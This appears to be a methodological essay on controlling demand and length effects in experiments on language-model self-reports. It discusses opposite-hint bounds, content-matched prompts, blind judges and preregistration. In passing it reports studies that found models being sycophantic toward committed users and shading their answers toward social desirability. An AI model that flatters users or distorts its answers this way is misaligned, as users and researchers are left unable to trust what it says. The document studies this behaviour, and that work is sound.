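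Truncating answers after generation is more transparent. The researcher lets the model finish, scores only the first 100 words of each answer, and can still score the full text for comparison. Answers shorter than 100 words should stay in the analysis as they are, because excluding them would select answers by their actual length.

The first 100 words of a long answer aren't equivalent to a complete 100-word answer, though. Han ran into this problem while preparing training examples for another part of the study. The style-trained model had become more likely to answer ambiguous questions about social groups, and Han wanted to know whether the short length of its training examples had caused this. Han trained a comparison model on the original long answers, cut at a sentence boundary to match the length of the short ones.

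The lengths matched closely, but cutting also made the examples less cautious, so the comparison varied caution as well as length. The share of examples with a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%, and the share with a hedge fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, because the examples opened with a definite answer and qualified it later. Cutting also didn't produce short answers, since models trained on the cut examples still wrote about 1,300 characters.

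Han then made short examples that kept the hedges, but this fix introduced another difference: 15.2% of the new examples ended with a question, compared with 3.1% of the style-training examples. Three training runs on the new examples gave results too scattered to interpret.

Scoring only the first 100 words can distort self-reports in the same way. If a chatbot begins with a flat denial and qualifies it in the second paragraph, the answer will look more certain than it is. If the framing also changes where the qualification comes, scoring only the opening will create a difference between framings that the full answers don't have.

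### Fixing the format

A rating or a choice among options fixes length more tightly than any word target. It doesn't remove demand, as the drop in Szeider's one-digit distress ratings showed, and it can lose some kinds of answers more than others. Han used a multiple-choice test in which the right response to an ambiguous question about social groups was "unknown". Every answer from the base model fitted the format, but after safety training 148 of 8,139 did not. Han checked the text of those 148 and found that 42 had chosen an option, 34 of them the stereotyped one. Discarding them would have made the model look slightly less biased than it was.

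The order of the options also affected the answers. The safety-trained model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time in the other two positions. For 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining when only the order changed. A self-report question with an option such as "I can't tell" could have the same problem. Researchers should therefore rotate the options identically under every framing and report how many answers broke the format under each framing.

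## Testing for demand, and testing demand and length together

Asking for 150 words under both framings doesn't stop one of them from hinting at the answer. An experimenter can deal with demand by measuring how far hints move the answers, removing hints from the prompt or the answer options, or hiding the hints from the judge.

### Hints in opposite directions

To bound the effect of demand, De Quidt and colleagues gave some participants a hint to do more than usual and others a hint to do less. If these hints are stronger than any the experiment already contains, the average answer people would give without any hint lies between the two groups' averages.

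The same reasoning gives bounds on a treatment effect. Let a⁺ be the average answer after a hint to go higher and a⁻ the average after a hint to go lower, with 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group. The lower bound comes from pushing the treatment group down and the control group up, and the upper bound from doing the reverse:

a⁻(1) − a⁺(0) ≤ treatment effect ≤ a⁺(1) − a⁻(0)

De Quidt and colleagues applied this to a task in which people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, either for a flat fee or with a bonus of one cent per 100 points. The bounds from the mild hints put the increase in effort from the bonus at 0.67 to 0.75 standard deviations. The stronger hints, which asked for a favour, gave bounds of 0.23 to 1.21. Both ranges exclude zero, so demand is unlikely to explain the increase.

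The complaints study could use the same method. These invented averages are markers per 100 words:

| Framing | Hint at less feeling | No hint | Hint at more feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Realistic | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Without a hint, the realistic framing adds 1.0. The bounds run from 2.2 − 2.5 = −0.3 to 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8. They include zero, so demand could explain the whole difference, but we can't conclude from them that it does.

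Giving both framings the same hint makes the expected answers more similar. The difference between the framings is then 0.9 when the hint suggests more feeling and 0.6 when it suggests less, so most of the effect seems to remain. This comparison removes the bias only if the hint overrides what the framings suggest and moves the answers equally under both. In the key-pressing experiment, all such estimates were within 10% of the ordinary estimate.

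The bounds also require that hints don't move answers the wrong way. When de Quidt and colleagues had people repeat a task with a strong hint, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% did the opposite. Language models may be less predictable. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that an explicit instruction against sycophancy could increase it, while *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) found that such an instruction tended to reduce it in nine open models. An experimenter therefore needs a condition with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of the hint, to check for each model that the two hints move answers in opposite directions.

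The added hint must also be stronger than the one already in the framing, which is harder to ensure. A sentence about what researchers expect may be a weaker cue than three paragraphs from upset customers. If so, the bounds will be too narrow, and a model unaffected by the sentence will look immune to demand even though other cues might still affect it. Stronger wording helps, unless it turns the hint into an instruction.

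Testing several kinds of hint makes the results depend less on a single sentence. Huang and colleagues presented each situation in eight versions, including one in which the user sounded confident, one in which the user asked for reassurance and one that pushed against agreement. They scored sensitivity as the share of pairs of versions that led to different verdicts. For example, if a model sides with the user in two of the eight versions, 12 of the 28 pairs differ, so the score is 0.43. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made models more sycophantic. Some models sided with users under nearly every version, so their sensitivity scores were low even though they were highly sycophantic. Ordinary sampling variation also raises the score, so a self-report study that uses this measure should repeat identical prompts for comparison.

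### Asking a separate instance what the study is about

Orne used what he called quasi-controls, people who learn about an experiment's procedure without going through it and then say what they think it tests or how a participant would behave. If their answers match the real results, the cues in the procedure alone could have produced those results.

The experimenter can open a new conversation with the language model, show it one framing and the question, and ask what the researchers hope to find. The model should see only one framing, because that is all it saw in the study. Suppose 85 of 100 instances shown the realistic prompt answer "more feeling", compared with 50 of 100 shown the neutral prompt. In that case the realistic prompt reveals the hypothesis, and the experimenter should rewrite and retest it.

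A correct guess about the hypothesis doesn't show that the cue changed the answer. De Quidt and colleagues asked participants afterwards which result the researchers wanted. The mild and strong hints shifted these guesses by similar amounts, although the strong hints changed behaviour more than four times as much as the mild ones. A cue can also change a model's output even if the model can't name the hypothesis, so a wrong guess doesn't rule out an effect.

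An experimenter can also ask the separate instance to predict the answer. If the predictions differ between framings as much as the actual reports do, the prompts may be conveying the expected result. But the predictions would also match the reports if the framing had a genuine effect on responses that the model could anticipate, so predictions are best used to find suspicious prompts.

### Prompts matched for content

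Another approach is to keep the claim in the prompt the same and vary only how the user expresses it. In *Ask don't tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" They turned each question into ten statements, half affirming the claim and half denying it. Some statements were plain, while others began with "I believe", "I am convinced" or the same phrases about "the user".

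GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times, and two judge models scored the answers for sycophancy. Scores were close to zero for questions and 24 percentage points higher for statements. Among statements, answers to convictions scored slightly higher than answers to beliefs, and both scored much higher than answers to plain claims. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary suggests that models infer how committed the user is and agree more when the user seems more committed.

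Answer length is unlikely to explain the differences in sycophancy. Dubois and colleagues asked for 150 to 200 words in every condition and included length in the analysis. Longer answers were, if anything, slightly less sycophantic.

The comparison between questions and statements has another weakness. The judges' instructions penalised uncritical agreement with the user's view, and a neutral question doesn't express a view, so questions may score low partly because there is less to agree with. The differences among the statements are more convincing because all of them make a claim.

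Dubois and colleagues also tested a system prompt that told the model to rewrite a statement as a question before answering. Because rewriting adds a step, their control prompt had the model repeat the statement unchanged before answering. Rewriting the statement as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic did. The extra step can't explain this reduction, because the control included it too.

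A self-report study could compare "Did sorting these complaints bother you?" with "I believe that sorting these complaints bothered you" and "I believe that sorting these complaints did not bother you". The two statements also serve as hints toward opposite answers. But content matching can't fully equalise the neutral and realistic prompts in the complaints study, because the experimenter wants to compare their content. It can only hold constant the facts that aren't under test.

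### Answer options matched for desirability

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, reduced models' tendency to give flattering answers by changing the answer options. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate personality statements for social desirability on a scale from 1 to 9. They then made 30 pairs of statements that described different traits but differed in desirability by at most 0.18. The tested models indicated which statement in each pair was more accurate, and by how much, instead of rating each statement separately.

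Nine models answered as 50 invented people with known personality profiles, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. Okada and colleagues measured the distortion for each trait as

d = average shift towards the desirable answer / standard deviation of the shifts

Every model shifted in the flattering direction on all five traits when the ratings were separate. The shifts were much smaller with matched pairs, often near zero, although some models still showed clear distortion.

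The matched pairs recovered the known profiles somewhat less accurately than the separate ratings did. This may be partly because the pairs gave 30 answers per questionnaire, while the separate ratings gave 60. Because the models were explicitly told to make a good impression, the experiment shows how far they can distort their answers when instructed to, not how much they do so unprompted.

For the complaints study, a pair might be "I was absorbed in the complaints" and "I was even-tempered while sorting them". Both reflect well on the model, but a prompt that hints at emotion still favours the first. The experimenter should therefore also choose options that the prompt suggests about equally strongly, perhaps using ratings from separate instances. A forced choice also prevents a model from denying both statements. It can show which state the model reports more readily, but not how often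 the model would report any state at all.

### Judges who don't see the framing

A judge model can introduce its own demand effects. If its input shows that an answer came from the realistic prompt, it may rate an ambiguous sentence as expressing more feeling. Researchers should therefore remove any text that reveals the condition and give the judge the answers in random order, without the prompts.

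A judge who cannot see the prompt may still be able to infer the condition from the answer. In the rewriting test by Dubois and colleagues, the model began each answer by quoting the user's statement or the question that replaced it, so a judge reading the whole answer could tell the two conditions apart. In the complaints study, a mention of the waiting customers would also reveal the condition. The experimenter can check for this by asking the judge to guess the framing of each answer. If the judge does much better than chance, the answers still reveal the condition. Deleting every such mention may remove part of the self-report, so it is worth scoring both the edited and the original answers.

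Researchers also need to check the judge against people. Huang and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 500 answers and found 86.4% agreement. But a judge with high overall agreement can still make more errors in one condition than another. If no answer reports a feeling, but the judge marks 5% of answers under the neutral framing and 15% under the realistic framing as reporting one, the study will show a 10-point effect that doesn't exist. Researchers should therefore report the judge's false positives and false negatives separately for each framing.

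### Should the model know the design?

Researchers normally hide an experiment's design from participants to limit demand effects. Gui and Toubia (2025) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that hiding it from a language model can create a different problem. They study market research in which a model plays a customer, but their argument also applies to framings.

Researchers told GPT-4o mini the current price of a grocery product and asked what it had cost on the customer's last visit. The higher the current price, the higher the past price the model gave. The model also gave higher prices for a rival product and more days until the product expired. These often rise together in a shop, but an experiment on price should change only the price. Random assignment ensures this with people because their past purchases already exist, whereas a model has to fill in the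 customer's past from the prompt, which includes the current price.

The simulated customers also behaved implausibly. Gui and Toubia varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the normal price and compared the model's choices with those of 991 people. The people bought less as the price rose, while the model's purchases first rose and then fell.

According to Gui and Toubia, the prompt is ambiguous between two questions:

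- What would the customer do if an experimenter set the price to this amount?
- What would a customer do in a situation where the price happens to be this amount?

In the second, the price can give information about the shop, the product and the customer, and models learn mostly from text about situations like this.

Specifying the missing facts can help, but it also draws attention to them. When the prompt gave the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival, though real shoppers are not that strict. In another test, researchers started with 14 demographic facts about each person. Adding a measure of how readily the person spends money cut the average error in predicted purchase rates from 0.225 to 0.097, but the error rose again as they added more traits, reaching about 0.19 with 30 facts.

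Their remedy is to reveal the design by stating in the prompt that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that the customer saw only one price. This reduced GPT-4o mini's average error from 0.532 to 0.397, and it helped every model they tested. After they trained the model on human answers, revealing the design reduced the error from 0.134 to 0.113.

These results support the remedy for simulations, but they don't isolate the effect of revealing the design, because the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behavior. Testing an expert prompt that kept the design hidden would show how much of the improvement came from the change of role.

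In the complaints study, a realistic prompt might lead the model to assume that a manager will read its answer or that the user is upset. Those assumptions are confounders if the claim is that high stakes change the answer, but they are part of the effect if the claim is only that this prompt changes it. The experimenter can look for them as Gui and Toubia did, by asking separate instances under each framing who will read the answer and why the user is asking. If the replies differ on an important fact, the experimenter can then state that fact identically in both prompts.

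Full disclosure is riskier in a self-report study than in a market simulation. Telling a model that researchers are comparing its descriptions of feeling under neutral and emotional prompts reveals that the conversation is a test and suggests the likely hypothesis. Asking the model to answer as an expert would turn its self-report into a prediction about a model. Gui and Toubia could also check their remedy against human purchases, but nobody has a set of correct self-reports to check against.

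A reasonable compromise is to keep the design hidden in the main conditions and add a smaller condition with partial disclosure. In the smaller condition, both framings could state that the task details were chosen at random, without mentioning feelings or the expected direction of the effect. If the effect is similar with and without this sentence, it is less likely to result from what the model inferred from the choice of details. If the effect changes a lot, the study should report both results, because the sentence might have removed a confounder or created a new cue.

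### Comparing reports with behaviour

None of these controls shows whether a report is accurate. Comparing reports with behaviour can, but in tests by Blandfort and Pawar, direct self-report barely tracked behaviour (a correlation of 0.04). Direct questions often drew the same denial every time. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, put its rate of giving in to pushback at 0% for every school subject, so its answers could not show which subjects it gives in on more. The correlation rose to 0.22 when a model chose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, which it can do without stating a rate.

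That improvement may not reflect self-knowledge. Asking about AI agents in general gave a correlation of 0.16, and other models' measured behaviour predicted a model's own behaviour with a correlation of 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar also found that, for harmful behaviours, estimates were 0.15 lower when the question was about the model itself rather than AI agents in general. They added this analysis after seeing the results, but it is a useful control for social desirability because only the subject of the question changes.

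Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found much better agreement between self-reports and behaviour under some conditions. They gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviours, such as how carefully the model intended to play a card game, and then measured those behaviours. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and instructions and correlated its reports with its behaviour across them. Questionnaires about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing about behaviour. The table gives the results for the specific questions and shows how well behaviour matched between the two setups.

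| Behaviour | Report and behaviour in one conversation | In separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the agreement between self-report and behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. The reports stayed fairly consistent (0.59), but the behaviour didn't. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire was priming the behaviour, so the earlier agreement was partly a product of the test. More of the agreement remained for honesty, which suggests that something outside the conversation influences both the report and the behaviour. This could be a stable tendency, or it could be the system prompt and sampling settings that the separate conversations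 shared. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

Self-reports therefore seem most useful when the question is about a specific, stable behaviour. Researchers should measure the self-report and the behaviour in separate conversations. In the complaints study, they could offer the model a chance to hand over the queue and check whether the framing that increases reports of strain also increases handovers. If it does, the framing affects more than the self-description, although the same cue could cause both changes.

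### A study that varies demand and length together

The complaints study can combine several of these controls by using three prompts: neutral, realistic and long-neutral. The long-neutral prompt is the active control with routine questions about opening hours, and is as long as the realistic prompt.

Each prompt appears with a hint that the researchers expect more feeling than usual, a hint that they expect less, or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The model answers with no set length, in about 100 words, or in about 200 words. Crossing prompt, added sentence and answer length gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conditions, all ending with the same question about the model's state. A smaller set of runs replaces that question with one about bicycle pumps, to measure how much each prompt lengthens an unrelated answer.

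Comparing the neutral and long-neutral prompts shows the effect of extra text and detail, and comparing the realistic and long-neutral prompts shows what the complaints add. The analysis compares answers by assigned length, as in Han's study of financial warnings, and keeps every answer in its assigned group.

#### How many tasks, and how many answers

If the study uses only one set of complaints, the result might depend on a single angry sentence, however many answers the experimenter collects. The unit of replication should be the task, so the study needs many tasks, such as checking invoices or moderating comments, each written in all three versions. With 40 tasks and ten answers per task in each of the 27 conditions, each model produces 27 × 40 × 10 = 10,800 answers.

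Suppose the effect of the framing varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5 markers per 100 words, and the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of 2. With J tasks and K answers per task under each framing, the standard error of the average effect is

√(0.5² / J + 2² / (J × K))

One task with 1,000 answers per framing gives a standard error of 0.50, while forty tasks with ten answers each per framing give 0.13 with fewer than half as many answers. The analysis must account for the grouping of answers by task. Huang and colleagues accounted for similar grouping by resampling whole situations, each with all its versions, when they calculated their margins of error. A claim about language models in general would also require testing many models.

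#### Reading the results

The table shows four invented patterns. Each number is the average marker count under the realistic prompt minus the count under the long-neutral one. In every row, the long-neutral prompt without a hint gets a 100-word answer with two markers. "Same hint" is the average of the two comparisons where both prompts have the same hint, and the last column of numbers gives the bounds from opposite hints.

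| Pattern | Free length, no hint | 100 words, no hint | 100 words, same hint | 100 words, bounds | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion only | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | The realistic prompt draws longer answers with the usual density of markers |
| Demand only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 to 1.1 | The difference disappears once both prompts suggest the same answer |
| Expansion and demand | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 to 1.1 | Answers are longer, and a cue makes them denser in markers |
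| Content effect | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.4 | A difference remains after controlling for both length and the tested cues |

The last two patterns look identical until the experimenter adds the hints. A study that controlled only length would report the same effect of 1.0 in both.

Real results will be less clear. Bounds that include zero show only that demand is a possible explanation, so the "demand only" reading also needs a same-hint difference close to zero with a narrow margin of error. A strong hint could produce that result artificially by making nearly every answer mention feelings, which would leave the framing little room to add more. The averages in each condition would show whether this had happened.

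The 200-word condition shows whether the effect depends on the space available. The hints may also change answer length, which the free-length conditions would show.

#### Preregistration and reporting

Language model experiments are easy to repeat, so an experimenter can try many wordings and report only the one that worked. If an experimenter tests 20 framings that have no effect, each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. The plan should name the main outcome and comparison, the marker list, the judge's instructions, the rules for refusals and the smallest effect that would matter.

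Pilot work is still necessary, but it should use separate tasks. Blandfort and Pawar developed their methods on one part of the data and committed to their main claims before scoring the rest. They reported that three of the expected results then failed to appear as stated.

The final report should give the exact prompts, model version, dates and sampling settings. For every condition, it should give the average and spread of answer lengths, the number of refusals, and the marker count and rate. It should also show results for each task, since a few tasks can account for the whole average effect. It should include the judge's error rates and the guesses about the hypothesis, even if they are unfavourable.

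#### Why a surviving effect isn't evidence of an internal state

A content effect that remains after every control in this design shows that the complaints change what the model writes about itself, beyond the effects of length and the tested cues. Training data could explain this effect without the model reporting an internal state. People who deal with angry customers often write about strain, so a passage about angry customers makes words about strain more likely.

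The experimenter could test this by asking how a human clerk, or an AI assistant in general, would feel during the same task. If the framing changes those answers as much as it changes the self-reports, the effect probably comes from general expectations about the situation. A change specific to the self-reports would be more interesting, but it could still come from learned patterns in how AI assistants describe themselves.

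Every condition in this study changes the prompt, and the prompt can influence the report directly. To show that a report tracks a state, researchers would have to change the state itself and keep the prompt the same, as Lindsey did.
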